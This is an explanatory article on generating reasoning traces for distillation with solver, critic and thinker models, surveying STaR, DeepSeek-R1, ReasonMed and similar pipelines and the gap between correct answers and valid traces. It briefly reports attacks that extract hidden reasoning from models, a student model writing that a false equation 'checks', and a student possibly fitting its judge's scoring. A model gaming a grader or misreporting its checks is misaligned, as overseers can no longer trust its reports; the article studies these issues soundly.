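# Generating reasoning traces with solver, thinker and critic models, and what automated verification can guarantee

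## Reasoning traces as training data, and the three roles

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the written working that a language model produces before its final answer, including calculations, guesses and changes of mind. Reasoning models, which write long traces before they answer, often learned to do so partly by imitation. One or more existing models (the teacher) write traces for a large set of problems, and a developer trains another model (the student) to reproduce them. This is called distillation, and it is ordinary practice. Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, a newsletter article by a developer of the Olmo models, describes those models as distilled from a mix of open and closed ones. It also describes Nvidia's latest Nemotron models as owing much to Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

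In the simplest setup, a teacher model solves each problem and its unedited output becomes the training data. Some developers instead divide the work into three roles. A solver attempts the problem, a critic judges the attempt, and a thinker rewrites the attempt into a longer trace that includes reflection and correction. An answer checker, often an ordinary program, then compares the final answer with a known one.

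### Imitating a trace, or earning a reward for an answer

Supervised fine-tuning means training a model to reproduce given example texts token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Here each example contains a question *x*, a trace *r* and an answer *y*. The student reads the question and predicts the next token, and the training program adjusts the student's parameters so that the token in the example becomes more likely. Then it does the same for the token after that. In slightly different notation, *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) gives the quantity that this procedure minimises:

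$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,r,y)\sim D}\left[\log p_\theta(r, y \mid x)\right]$$

*D* is the collection of examples, and $p_\theta(r, y \mid x)$ is the probability that a student with parameters θ assigns to the whole text of trace and answer. That probability is a product over tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. In this plain form, every term has the same weight. The formula doesn't distinguish false steps from true ones, so training teaches the student to reproduce both.

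In reinforcement learning on checked answers, the model writes its own traces rather than copying supplied text. A program scores each final answer, and training makes high-scoring attempts more probable. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way. The rewards depended on the correctness of the answer and the format of the output. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* that the rewards did not depend directly on what the trace contained.

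Imitation gives much denser guidance than a reward does. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that laboratories use teachers because a teacher can give feedback on every token, while a reward is one number for a whole attempt. Their argument is about a variant in which the teacher grades text the student has written, but a student that copies stored traces also gets a signal on every token. The drawback is that the student then depends on the quality of the text it copies.

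### From STaR to DeepSeek-R1

Someone still has to write the traces, and human-written ones are expensive. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, had a model write its own. They started from a set of questions with known answers and a handful of worked examples (ten, for instance), and ran a loop:

1. The model reads the worked examples and writes a trace and an answer for each question.
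2. If the answer matches the reference, the trace goes into the training set.
3. If it does not match, the model sees the right answer as a hint and writes a justification for it. A justification that ends on the right answer also goes into the training set, without the hint, as if the model had needed no help.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original model on everything they have kept, and the improved model begins the next round.

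The third step, called rationalization, is needed because the loop otherwise stalls, since a model that trains only on problems it already solves gets no signal from the ones it fails. In one hinted prompt, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, "grocery cart" is marked as the correct option, and the model only has to explain why.

The base model, GPT-J, has 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-way multiple-choice questions about everyday life, it reached 60.0% when fine-tuned to give answers directly. STaR raised this to 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them, close to the 73.0% of a directly fine-tuned GPT-3, a model about thirty times larger. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, STaR raised accuracy from 5.8% to 10.1%, and hints added almost nothing (10.7%). Justifications written from a hint covered only 0.5% of the GSM8K training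 problems, against 8.5% for CommonsenseQA, because a weak model can still fail to find the steps to an answer it has been given.

STaR keeps traces that lead to right answers, on the assumption that they are better than those that lead to wrong ones. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledged that this assumption can fail. A guess among five options is right about one time in five, whatever the reasoning, and they wrote that yes-or-no questions would yield many poor traces, with no known way to filter them. They also tried more random sampling as an alternative to hints, but it produced more right answers with wrong reasoning, and models trained on the resulting traces were consistently worse.

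Their loop is closer to reinforcement learning than it looks. Take as the goal the expected number of right answers, and let $\hat r_i$ and $\hat y_i$ be the trace and answer that the model samples for question $x_i$. The direction in which to change the parameters is then

$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}(\hat y_i = y_i)\,\nabla \log p(\hat y_i, \hat r_i \mid x_i)\right]$$

where the indicator **1** equals 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The indicator does the work of the filter: a failed attempt contributes zero, and a successful one contributes the same term that fine-tuning on it would. Zelikman and colleagues describe STaR as an approximation to this, since it samples one high-probability attempt per question and takes many training steps on the same batch. Current algorithms go a little further. Group Relative Policy Optimization, which DeepSeek used for R1-Zero,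 scores each attempt against others on the same question, so attempts below the average become less likely.

STaR's traces were a few lines long. Long traces became a standard training material after January 2025, when DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to produce around 800,000 examples, many with false starts and self-corrections left in. TheSequence's *The Trace Is the Teacher* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek filtered the examples for correctness and readability, then used them to train existing open Qwen models (1.5 to 32 billion parameters) and Llama models (8 and 70 billion) with supervised fine-tuning alone, without reinforcement learning. The filtering is a form of rejection sampling, in which a developer generates many attempts and keeps only those that pass a check.

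### Why developers construct traces

Copying a trace requires seeing it, and the leading American laboratories hide their models' traces. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, says that companies typically hide the full chain of thought from users. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) explains that they do so because the trace can reveal information withheld from the final answer and can help others reproduce the model's capabilities. Users of OpenAI's models see a summary instead.

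OpenAI measured how much a student model loses by learning from summaries of a teacher's reasoning instead of the exact traces, and published the comparison in *Combatting adversarial distillation* on 20 November 2026. The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 reported the set-up and the figures in *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). A teacher of the same class as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship that September, worked through programming and defensive security tasks. Two students started as the same model, and one trained on the summaries that users see while the other trained on the exact traces. Both then went through light reinforcement learning on correct answers. OpenAI tested them on two benchmarks of cybersecurity skill under different token limits.

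| Test and condition | Student of summaries | Student of exact traces |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning, largest budget | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro, before reinforcement learning, largest budget | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| ExploitBench, after reinforcement learning, largest budget | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro, after reinforcement learning, largest budget | 30.6% | 38.4% |
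| ExploitBench, after reinforcement learning, small budget | 18.0% | 13.6% |

The largest budget was about 520,000 tokens and the small one about 16,000. At the largest budget, the student trained on exact traces scored higher on both tests. At the small budget it scored lower on ExploitBench, perhaps because it had learned to reason at a length that the limit cut off, though the reported figures are not enough to establish the cause. Reinforcement learning also narrowed the gap on SEC-bench Pro, from nearly 12 points to under 8. The experiment covered one student model, one training recipe and one field, and the company behind it has an interest in showing that hiding traces is worthwhile. It is still fairly direct evidence that the detailed reasoning contains something the summary lacks. The experiment did not test whether traces reconstructed by other models would contain it too.

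Extracting reasoning traces from models is also getting harder. In OpenAI's internal tests, attacks meant to recover the reasoning behind earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original defences and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the amount of data distillers harvest from its Claude models has fallen by around 90 to 99%. OpenAI changed its terms on the same day as its report. Anyone building a rival to OpenAI's models is now forbidden from using them to write training data or to grade, rank or filter it, so the ban covers critics as well as solvers.

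Open-weight reasoning models do print their traces in full, so a developer can copy them, but there are still reasons to rewrite them. On the hardest problems, every attempt may fail and leave no correct trace to copy, a gap that STaR's hints addressed. A developer may also want shorter traces, because a student picks up the form of the traces it trains on. *Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026) collected about 283,000 correct traces from each of two open teachers and had other models compress them to between 8.6% and 21.0% of their original length. Students trained on the compressed traces wrote outputs 3 to 19 times shorter than students trained on the raw ones.

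### One price, four jobs

A small problem shows the division of work. A price of 50 rises by 20% and then falls by 20%. What is it now?

The *solver*, the model that attempts the problem and proposes a solution, answers 50 because it treats the two changes as cancelling out. The *critic* reads the attempt and can return a verdict, a score, a ranking of several attempts or written guidance. Here it returns guidance, pointing out that the second 20% applies to 60, the price after the rise, not 50. The *thinker* takes the attempt and the guidance and writes a longer trace, which reads roughly: "The price rises by 10, to 60. A fall of 20% looks as if it should undo the rise and bring back 50. But the fall is 20% of 60, which is 12, so the price ends at 48." The *answer checker* compares 48 with the reference answer and finds a match, so the trace goes to the student.

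Papers use other names for the thinker, such as reflector, refiner and rethinker, and one model can play several roles under different prompts. STaR used a single model as the solver and, once it had the hint, as something like a thinker. It had no critic, and its only check was to compare answers. For code, the answer checker usually runs tests on the program instead of comparing it with a reference.

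An informed critic is given the reference answer or a source document, and a blind critic is not. An informed critic could reject the solver's 50 simply because the reference answer is 48, while a blind critic has to find the mistake about the base of the percentage. Pipelines also vary a great deal in how they use the critic's judgment, from discarding a trace to guiding its revision.

The match on 48 establishes *answer correctness*, which means that the final answer is correct, provided the reference is. It does not establish *trace validity*, which requires each step to follow from the problem and the earlier steps, so that the trace derives the answer. Suppose the thinker had written that 20% of 60 is 10, and that 60 minus 10 is 48. Both statements are false, but the checker passes the trace because the errors cancel. Puduppully and colleagues argue that researchers often conflate the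 two properties, partly because nobody can mechanically check most traces written in ordinary language.

A check's false acceptance rate is the share of wrong items that it accepts, and its false rejection rate is the share of right items that it rejects, as when a crude program expects "48" and discards "forty-eight". Neither rate gives the share of the remaining data that is wrong, because that also depends on how often the solver is right. If a solver makes 1,000 attempts at hard problems and 100 are right, a check with a false acceptance rate of 5% and a false rejection rate of 10% keeps 90 right attempts and 45 wrong ones, so a third of the training set is wrong.

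Arithmetic answers can be checked against a key, but there may be no reference for whether a legal argument holds or an essay represents its source fairly. A critic's judgment is then the only check. In both kinds of subject, the value of such a pipeline depends on what a pass guarantees about the trace, given what the checker or critic had access to, and on what the student learns from faulty traces that pass. Experiments with deliberately damaged traces suggest that the student does not simply absorb the whole fault, even though the fine-tuning formula weights every token equally.

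## How the solver and the thinker build a long trace

### The solver's attempts

A solver usually makes several attempts at each problem. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right is $1-(1-p)^k$. A solver that is right 5% of the time therefore has a 56% chance of getting at least one right answer in sixteen attempts. If it is right 1% of the time, that chance is only 15%, so extra sampling is a poor way to solve the hardest problems.

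Extra attempts are useful even when nobody filters them. In *Open Thoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) compared one, four and sixteen answers per question while keeping the training set at 31,600 examples, so more answers per question meant fewer questions. With science questions, the student's average score varied little, staying between 34.2 and 36.2 in every variant. With mathematics questions, four answers did best and sixteen came second. They chose sixteen for their final set of 1.2 million examples because it produces more examples from a limited stock of good questions. *Symbolic Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (2023) had already recommended several varied traces per question.

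How much the attempts vary depends on the temperature, *T*. A model gives every possible next token *i* a raw score $z_i$ and draws a token with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Lower temperatures make the attempts more alike, and higher ones make them more varied and more error-prone. If one token is twice as likely as another at a temperature of 1, it is about 2.7 times as likely at 0.7. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *O1 Replication Journey*, drew 20 answers per question at 0.7 when they wanted right and wrong answers to compare. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Small Reasoning LLMs with Cognitive Preference Alignment*, used 0.7 for every role in their pipeline. In the STaR experiments, more randomness produced more right answers reached by wrong reasoning.

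The best solver for this purpose need not be the strongest model. Guha and colleagues found that students trained on traces from QwQ-32B, an open Qwen model, outperformed those trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1, by 1.9 points on average with code questions and 2.6 with mathematics. Yet DeepSeek-R1 itself scores clearly higher on several of the same tests. A developer apparently has to train students to find out which teacher is good. Using several teachers can also help. In *MAGDi* (2024), a 7-billion-parameter student learned more from a mix of different teachers than from one, and still more from the correct traces those teachers wrote after discussing the problem with each other.

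### Writing with the answer in view

A solver normally works without the reference answer, while a thinker often has it. STaR gave the model the answer after a failed attempt, and Cai and colleagues gave their thinker the problem, the answer and an existing trace to rewrite. Qin and colleagues went further in one of their pipelines by giving a model a human solution of a few lines to expand into thousands of tokens. They prompted the model to write with "a tone of discovery", as if it were working through the problem for the first time.

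A thinker that sees the answer may write a justification backwards from it. A blind solver sees only the question $x$ and samples its trace $r$ from $p(r \mid x)$, while the thinker also sees the answer $y$ and samples from $p(r \mid x, y)$. The student will later have only the question. The thinker's trace may pick exactly the right substitution on the first try, with nothing in the problem to suggest it. The student can then learn nothing about how to find that substitution, even if every step is valid.

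A worse outcome is a false step that happens to give the right answer. In one of Cai and colleagues' incorrect traces, the problem is to find the area of a triangle with corners at (0,0), (3,0) and (0,4), which is 6. The trace adds the three sides, 3 + 4 + 5, and halves the sum. That also gives 6, but half the perimeter is not the area of a triangle, and the method fails for almost any other triangle.

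Showing the writer the answer also makes the answer checker less informative. Matching the answer of 6 is some evidence of good reasoning from a solver that hasn't seen it, but hardly any from a writer that has, because the writer could have copied it.

Still, backward-written traces can be useful training material. *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation* (2025) starts from finished pieces of writing and constructs the thinking that might have led to them. Leaving out its 20,000 synthetic traces lowered the student model's performance more than any other change in the experiment. This result offers little support for using such traces in mathematics, because a plausible essay plan is useful even if nobody followed it, but a derivation step can sound natural and still be false.

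### A search tree laid end to end

OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 with its full traces hidden. Qin and colleagues spent the following weeks trying to build similar traces themselves, and later pipelines borrowed from what they tried. Their main method turned a search into a text:

1. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model proposes several possible first steps, then several continuations of each, and so on. The result is a tree with the problem at its root.
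2. A judge model marks each step as right or wrong and explains why. At each level the program keeps only a few of the steps marked right and continues from those.
3. The program finds a path from the root to a correct answer.
4. It walks along that path, but at some points it first takes a wrong turning, follows it to the end and comes back. A limit on the number of trials at each point keeps the trace from growing without end.
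5. It joins all the steps in the order of the walk and inserts the judge's explanation wherever a step was wrong.

The second step prunes the tree to limit computation. Without pruning, three candidates per step over ten steps would produce 3¹⁰, or 59,049, steps in the last level alone. To judge the steps, Qin and colleagues first used Math-Shepherd, a small model that estimates the probability that a step is correct, but it performed poorly on hard problems, so they replaced it with OpenAI's o1-mini.

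For the price of 50 that rises by 20% and then falls by 20%, such a trace might read: "The price rises to 60. The fall cancels the rise, so the price is 50 again. That is wrong, because the second 20% applies to 60. The fall is 12, so the price is 48."

Students trained on these raw joined-up drafts did poorly. Qin and colleagues then told GPT-4o to rewrite the drafts so that they read smoothly, but to keep every step, including the wrong ones. They trained one copy of a student on 327 of these long traces and another on the direct solutions from the same 327 trees. On 500 problems from the MATH competition set, the student trained on long traces scored 47.0% and the one trained on direct solutions scored 38.6%. With a different starting model, the scores were 42.8% and 34.8%.

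Eight points is a large gain from 327 examples, and taking both versions from the same trees was a sensible control. But unlike the short traces, the long ones contain errors and recoveries. They also have more text, and GPT-4o, a much stronger model than the student, had reworked that text. The comparison can't show how much each of these differences contributed to the gain.

Qin and colleagues also saw a flaw in flattening a tree, because the later steps often do not depend on the reflection before them. In the example above, the model generated "the fall is 12" directly from "the price rises to 60", without the mistaken branch in its context. They therefore designed a dialogue in which a policy model reasons step by step and a critique model indicates after each stretch whether to continue or go back. Once the dialogue reaches the right answer, it becomes the trace. The policy model generates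 its next step with the criticism in its context, so the correction can respond to that criticism. Qin and colleagues describe this method but give no separate results for it.

### Drafts, advice and a judge's voice

Literary translation has no answer key, and a search tree makes little sense for it. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *DRT*, built their traces from successive drafts. They collected 63,000 sentences from about 400 old English books, all containing similes or metaphors that a literal Chinese translation would spoil. One open model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, served as translator, advisor and evaluator. The translator translated the key words and then wrote a first draft. The advisor criticised the draft, and the evaluator scored it out of 100. The translator then wrote a new draft using the advice and score, and the process repeated until the score passed a threshold or the maximum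 number of rounds was reached.

Wang and colleagues then dropped any round that left the score unchanged, and discarded the whole example if fewer than three rounds remained. GPT-4o rewrote each remaining example as a "long first-person self-reflection description", with the highest-scoring draft as the final translation, even if a later draft existed. That left 22,264 examples, nearly three quarters of which contain three rounds of refinement.

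The evaluator was fairly reliable on this material. When human annotators compared pairs of translations for 200 sentences, its scores agreed with them 92.5% of the time. The students also improved, though results varied by measure. A 14-billion-parameter student trained on the traces scored 77.4 on a GPT-4o version of the same evaluator, against 74.5 for a student trained on the same translations without traces. The student with traces scored slightly lower on BLEU, which counts words and phrases shared with a reference translation (36.5 against 37.6). The human evaluation is better evidence than the GPT-4o scores, which favour the method because they apply the standards that shaped the training data. Three readers picked the best and worst of four systems' translations, and the student with traces came out ahead on fluency, accuracy and literary quality. However, the students with traces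 took 12 to 14 times as long to translate a sentence.

In *R²-Write*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply a similar loop to essays, reports and other open-ended writing. They first found that existing reasoning models gain very little from thinking before they write. Qwen3-30B-A3B has separate thinking and non-thinking models, which scored 73.9 and 24.6 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition but 79.1 and 78.2 on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks. The traces for writing tasks contained a lot of planning but almost no checking or backtracking.

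To supply the missing behaviour, a writer model drafts an answer, and a judge model scores it and comments on it using criteria made for that task. The writer then rewrites the comments as its own reflection. The prompt encourages phrases such as "Wait, I found that..." to make the reflection sound spontaneous. The writer revises the draft accordingly, and the judge scores the revision. Liu and colleagues keep revisions that raise the score and allow at most three rounds. The finished trace contains the first draft and the reflections, with no sign that a second model found the faults.

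Liu and colleagues compared three ways of training the same 8-billion-parameter student, which scored 71.8 on WritingBench before this training. Its score rose to 76.7 with training on the final answers alone, 78.8 with ordinary traces from a larger Qwen model, and 80.7 with traces that included the added reflections. They credit the reflections for the difference, which is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect. The student trained on final answers had no traces to learn from, and the one trained on ordinary traces also learned from different answers. A cleaner test would keep the improved answers and pair them with traces of equal length that contain no reflection.

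### Longer or shorter traces for a small student

While the pipelines above add material to a trace, Cai and colleagues' Critique-Rethink-Verify (CRV) sometimes removes it, because a correct trace can still be useless to a small model. CRV starts from 17,000 problems with traces by DeepSeek-R1. A critic rates each trace for a student model with about 7 billion parameters. "Easy" means the trace skips steps the student would need, "hard" means it is too complicated for the student to follow, and "medium" means it suits the student and can stay as it is.

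The thinker, called the rethinker here, expands the easy traces and simplifies the hard ones. In one example, the original trace gives the determinant of a matrix and then the inverse, without showing the steps between. The expanded version calculates the determinant, builds the intermediate matrix and then divides. In the triangle problem, the original uses vectors and a determinant, while the simplified version uses the right angle and takes half of base times height. A verifier then predicts whether the small model could reach the answer from the new trace, and sends failures back for up to three rewrites. A trace that passes must also get a "medium" rating from the critic.

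By default, the same 32-billion-parameter model fills all three roles and has to predict what a smaller model could follow, which is the weakest part of the method. Cai and colleagues tried a 7-billion-parameter model as the critic, and it did worse on most tests, probably because it couldn't follow some of the traces it had to rate.

Their main results for a 7-billion-parameter student are these:

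| Test | Original traces | CRV without rewriting | Full CRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 20.0 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 80.0 | 83.4 | 84.0 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 92.3 | 92.7 | 91.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 37.4 | 40.9 | 38.4 |
| LiveCodeBench V2 (programming) | 31.3 | 34.3 | 34.4 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 76.1 | 76.4 | 76.5 |
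| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 43.6 | 45.7 | 45.8 |

On these figures the pipeline helps, but the rewriting adds almost nothing and lowers the GPQA Diamond score by 2.5 points. Cai and colleagues suspect that the rethinker introduces some errors. The scores in the middle column also appear in the paper's comparison of critics, where the students are described as having trained on *rewritten* traces. The two labels can't both be right, so we can't tell from this experiment what the rewriting contributes.

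*MiCoTA* (2025) also supports the general idea of fitting traces to the student. It merges a mid-sized model trained on long traces with the original model from before that training. The merged model writes traces about half as long with no loss of accuracy, and small students learn more easily from these than from a strong teacher's full-length traces.

### Whether the corrections are real

All of these methods produce text that reads as if someone noticed a mistake and fixed it. The text records a real correction only if the mistake existed and noticing it led to the new step. Flattened trees don't meet the second condition, because the search found the right branch independently. The translation and writing loops do, because the translator or writer revised after reading specific criticism. But in those traces, the translator or writer appears to have noticed the problems that a separate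 judge pointed out. The student therefore learns to produce both the criticism and the response without a judge.

The rewriting can also break the connection. In an example trace from Wang and colleagues, the comment on the last revision praises a Chinese phrase that the revision had just replaced. The comment reports no significant problems, but the final translation still changes the ending of the sentence. A student that imitates this learns to approve a draft and then change it without giving a reason.

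A student model's own corrections can mix real checks with wording that only imitates a check. Qin and colleagues show their trained model solving for two unknown coefficients, *a* and *b*, in a product of polynomials. It makes an arithmetic slip and gets *a* = −3.5. When it tests this value in another equation, it writes that −16 equals −10 − 7 and that the equation "checks", although the right-hand side is −17. The next equation fails too, but this time the model identifies the mismatch, writes "Wait a second" and finds the correct value, −3. Its final answer is right.

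For this reason, counting words such as "wait" is a poor way to measure reflection. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a common kind of reflection that merely confirms a step that was already correct. *Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that cutting redundant reflection mostly removes repeated checks and digressions and leaves the main derivation intact. A check that finds no error can still be useful, but a student trained on traces full of such checks learns to write checks without seeing one that catches an error.

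Liu and colleagues measure the quality of the student's reflections most directly. A judge model finds each passage where the student flags a problem, then checks whether the problem is real, whether the proposed change fits the task's criteria, and whether the final text makes that change. A passage scores +1 if it meets all three conditions and −1 otherwise. After fine-tuning on the constructed traces, the student averaged 0.586 on WritingBench. If that is a plain average of the scores, about 79% of its reflections passed. When they also used this score as a reward in reinforcement learning, the average rose to 0.805, or about 90% passing by the same calculation. Some of that rise may come from the student fitting the judge's scoring, since the training rewarded the same three conditions that the test measured.

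The reflections that pass can be quite concrete. In one example, the model is planning a week of events at a shopping centre, notices that a celebrity appearance and a light show need the same plaza at the same time, and moves the light show to the evening. A reader can verify both the clash and the repair in the draft, so the correction is equally good whether or not a judge originally taught the model to look for such clashes.

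### How much reflection helps

Longer thinking helps a finished model. Guha and colleagues varied how many tokens Claude 3.7 could use to think before answering. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, its accuracy rose from 18.0% without thinking to 51.3% with a limit of about 63,000 tokens. On GPQA Diamond, it rose from 60.1% to about 76% at roughly 12,000 tokens, then levelled off. A higher limit allows more ordinary working as well as more reflection, so we can't tell from these gains how much each contributes.

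Smaller interventions had different results. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) made a finished reasoning model less likely to write words such as "wait". Accuracy on MATH500 barely changed at any difficulty level, and responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter. In *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*, removing "Hmm" and "Wait" from the prompts that generate the training traces had mixed effects. These results are compatible with Claude's gains from longer thinking, because a model that can no longer write "wait" can still check its work in other words and keeps whatever it learned from long traces. The model still needs the working around the marker words, but the words themselves seem mostly dispensable.

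The student's size also matters. In the MACoT experiments, a little reflection helped a small student, but a lot hurt it. This fits the finding in *MiCoTA* that small students learn better from traces of half the usual length. The effects of length and reflection are again hard to separate, though, because traces with more reflection are usually longer.

Compared with reinforcement learning on the answers alone, Liu and colleagues' reward for sound reflections shortened the student's traces by about 20% and raised its WritingBench score from 82.2 to 83.8. The gain is small and depends on a model's judgment of the writing, but extra length cannot explain it, because the traces were shorter.

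## How the critic controls what is kept

A critic can control the training data by accepting or rejecting a finished trace, ranking several finished traces, sending one back for repair, or guiding the solver's next step. *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision* (2024) formalizes the exchange between solver and critic as follows. The solver reads a problem $x$ and writes an attempt $y = \pi_\theta(x)$, which includes both trace and answer. The critic reads the problem and the attempt and writes a critique $c = \pi_\phi(x, y)$. The solver may then revise its attempt, $y' = \pi_\theta(x, y, c)$. If no program can score the attempt, the critic must both judge whether it is right and explain what to change, and a model can be good at one of these tasks and poor at the other.

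| Control | What the critic sees | What it returns | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | The problem and one finished trace | A verdict, sometimes with a reason | The pipeline keeps or discards the trace |
| Rank | The problem and several finished traces | An order, or the names of the best | The pipeline keeps the top one or two |
| Send back for repair | The problem and one finished trace | A diagnosis and suggestions | A solver or thinker revises the trace |
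| Guide the next step | The problem and an unfinished trace | A hint | The solver writes the next step with the hint in view |

In each case an informed critic also sees the reference answer or a source document.

Accepting or rejecting leaves the solver's text unchanged, but it can't help when every attempt at a problem fails. Ranking always produces a winner, even if all the candidates are bad, so it makes sense to reject first and rank what is left. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme for ranking answers, used for models that the publisher Thomson Reuters built from open Qwen models. Several open models answered the same question. A judge with a reference answer compared the answers in pairs, and a program ranked them by number of wins. Chen and colleagues excluded the judge's model family from answering, because a judge may favour text like its own.

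Repairing an answer requires more than a verdict from the critic, because a verdict alone doesn't show what to change. In *Double-Checker* (2025), each critique contains an analysis, suggestions for improvement and a verdict. But an answer can improve after criticism simply because the solver got another try. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, separated the two effects by pairing thirteen open models as solvers and critics. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, solvers averaged 43.9% after up to ten attempts when they were only prompted to revise, 48.6% with feedback from a copy of themselves, and 60.5% with the best critic for each solver. Choosing the best critic after seeing the results inflates the last figure a little, but that alone probably doesn't explain a gap of almost 17 points over plain retrying.

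When the critic guides each next step, it can intervene before a mistake spreads through the rest of the trace. This requires a call to the critic at every step. The critic must also judge an unfinished argument, in which a gap may be a fault or a step the solver has not reached yet.

### ReasonMed: nine attempts and three routes

Sun, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonMed*, combined rejection, ranking and repair in a pipeline for medical exam questions. It works as follows:

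1. Sun and colleagues collected 194,925 questions from the training and development portions of existing medical test sets. One of these, MedMCQA, supplied 94% of them.
2. Three models with 70 to 72 billion parameters, two general and one medical, each answered every question at three temperatures. That gave nine traces per question, about 1.75 million in all. The prompt told them to restate the question, pick out the clinical details, assess every option, rule options out, compare the rest and conclude.
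3. A verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, read the question, the options, the correct answer and one trace. It judged whether the trace found the key clinical factors, considered every option, led logically to the correct answer and avoided factual errors. It returned "Correct" or "Error" with a reason of one or two sentences. It rejected one trace for inaccuracies about how the hormone vasopressin affects the breakdown of glycogen, and for dismissing another option, oxytocin, without full consideration.
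4. The number of failed traces determined what happened to the question.

| Failed traces out of nine | Route | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Easy | A ranker picks the best two of the traces that passed |
| 5 to 7 | Medium | The ranker picks the best two, and GPT-4o-mini rewrites them |
| 8 or 9 | Difficult | OpenAI's o1 writes new traces from scratch |

Qwen2.5-72B was again used as the ranker, with the correct answer in its prompt. It selected the top two traces and generated a one-sentence reason for excluding each of the others. Sun and colleagues had considered scoring each trace separately, but ties would have made it hard to pick the top two. The final set has about 370,000 examples, slightly under two per question.

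On the medium route, GPT-4o-mini rewrites a trace that has passed, using the verifier's reasons for rejecting other attempts at the same question. It is instructed to address each of the errors in those attempts. Failed traces never reach the student, but the rewritten trace can warn against their mistakes. GPT-4o-mini also sees the correct answer, so there is the usual risk that it works backwards from the answer to a justification.

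Traces for the most difficult questions get the least checking. Sun and colleagues describe no second pass through the verifier for traces that GPT-4o-mini or o1 wrote, so on difficult questions the student learns from text that no critic in the pipeline has judged. On easy questions, both surviving traces passed the verifier in their final form. Qwen2.5-72B was also one of the three solvers, so it verified and ranked its own traces alongside those of the other two.

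Sun and colleagues tested whether the rewriting helped by having GPT-4o score 1,000 medium-route traces out of ten. The average rose from 7.37 before rewriting to 8.17 after. This is weak evidence, because GPT-4o was grading the work of a smaller model from its own family. Completeness was one of the scoring criteria, and the rewriter had been told to write an "exceptionally comprehensive" explanation, so longer text could earn a higher score without being more accurate. GPT-4o also wasn't given the correct answer, which the verifier, ranker and rewriter had all received. In the same kind of test, the finished dataset scored 8.45, against 8.03 and 8.18 for two earlier medical datasets. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that both their filtering and quality assessment rely entirely on language models, which may share systematic errors.

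The student model's exam results don't depend on a judge's preferences. Sun and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B, one on the traces, one on short summaries of them, and one on both. The table compares them with two earlier medical models of similar size.

| Model | All tests | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on summaries | 67.0 | 67.5 | 60.9 | 80.0 | 225 |
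| Trained on traces | 69.1 | 66.3 | 64.7 | 80.0 | 555 |
| Trained on both (ReasonMed-7B) | 69.6 | 66.9 | 65.1 | 82.0 | 626 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B | 64.4 | 68.4 | 57.5 | 74.0 | 446 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 65.5 | 65.4 | 61.0 | 74.6 | 469 |

ReasonMed-7B leads the better of the two earlier models by about four points overall. Much of that lead comes from MedMCQA, which supplied nearly all the training questions and makes up 55% of the test questions. On MedQA, ReasonMed-7B scores below HuatuoGPT-o1-7B. Sun and colleagues point out that ReasonMed-7B beats Llama 3.1 70B by 4.6 points on PubMedQA, but the stated uncertainty on ReasonMed-7B's score there is 5.5 points. The Llama model is ahead overall, at 72.9. Their comparison leaves out Qwen2.5-7B before training, so it doesn't show how much training on the traces improved its performance.

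### Reasoning with Grounded Critique: one hint at a time

ReasonMed could rely on an answer key because its questions came from exams. Chen and colleagues wanted traces for legal and tax work, where a good answer may be an argument several paragraphs long. They took expert-written documents and had a model generate questions that each document answers. Each question had to contain all the facts needed to answer it, because the answering model never sees the document. The document then serves as the answer key, leaving only the reasoning to be generated.

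Their method for supplying it, Reasoning with Grounded Critique, takes a question $q$, a document $d$ and a maximum number of rounds $N$. It uses two models: a critic $\kappa$, and the target model $\pi$, which is the model that Chen and colleagues are going to train. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. **Crystallise**, $A \leftarrow \kappa(q, d)$. The critic reads the document and restates it as a structured argument about the question, with its citations intact.
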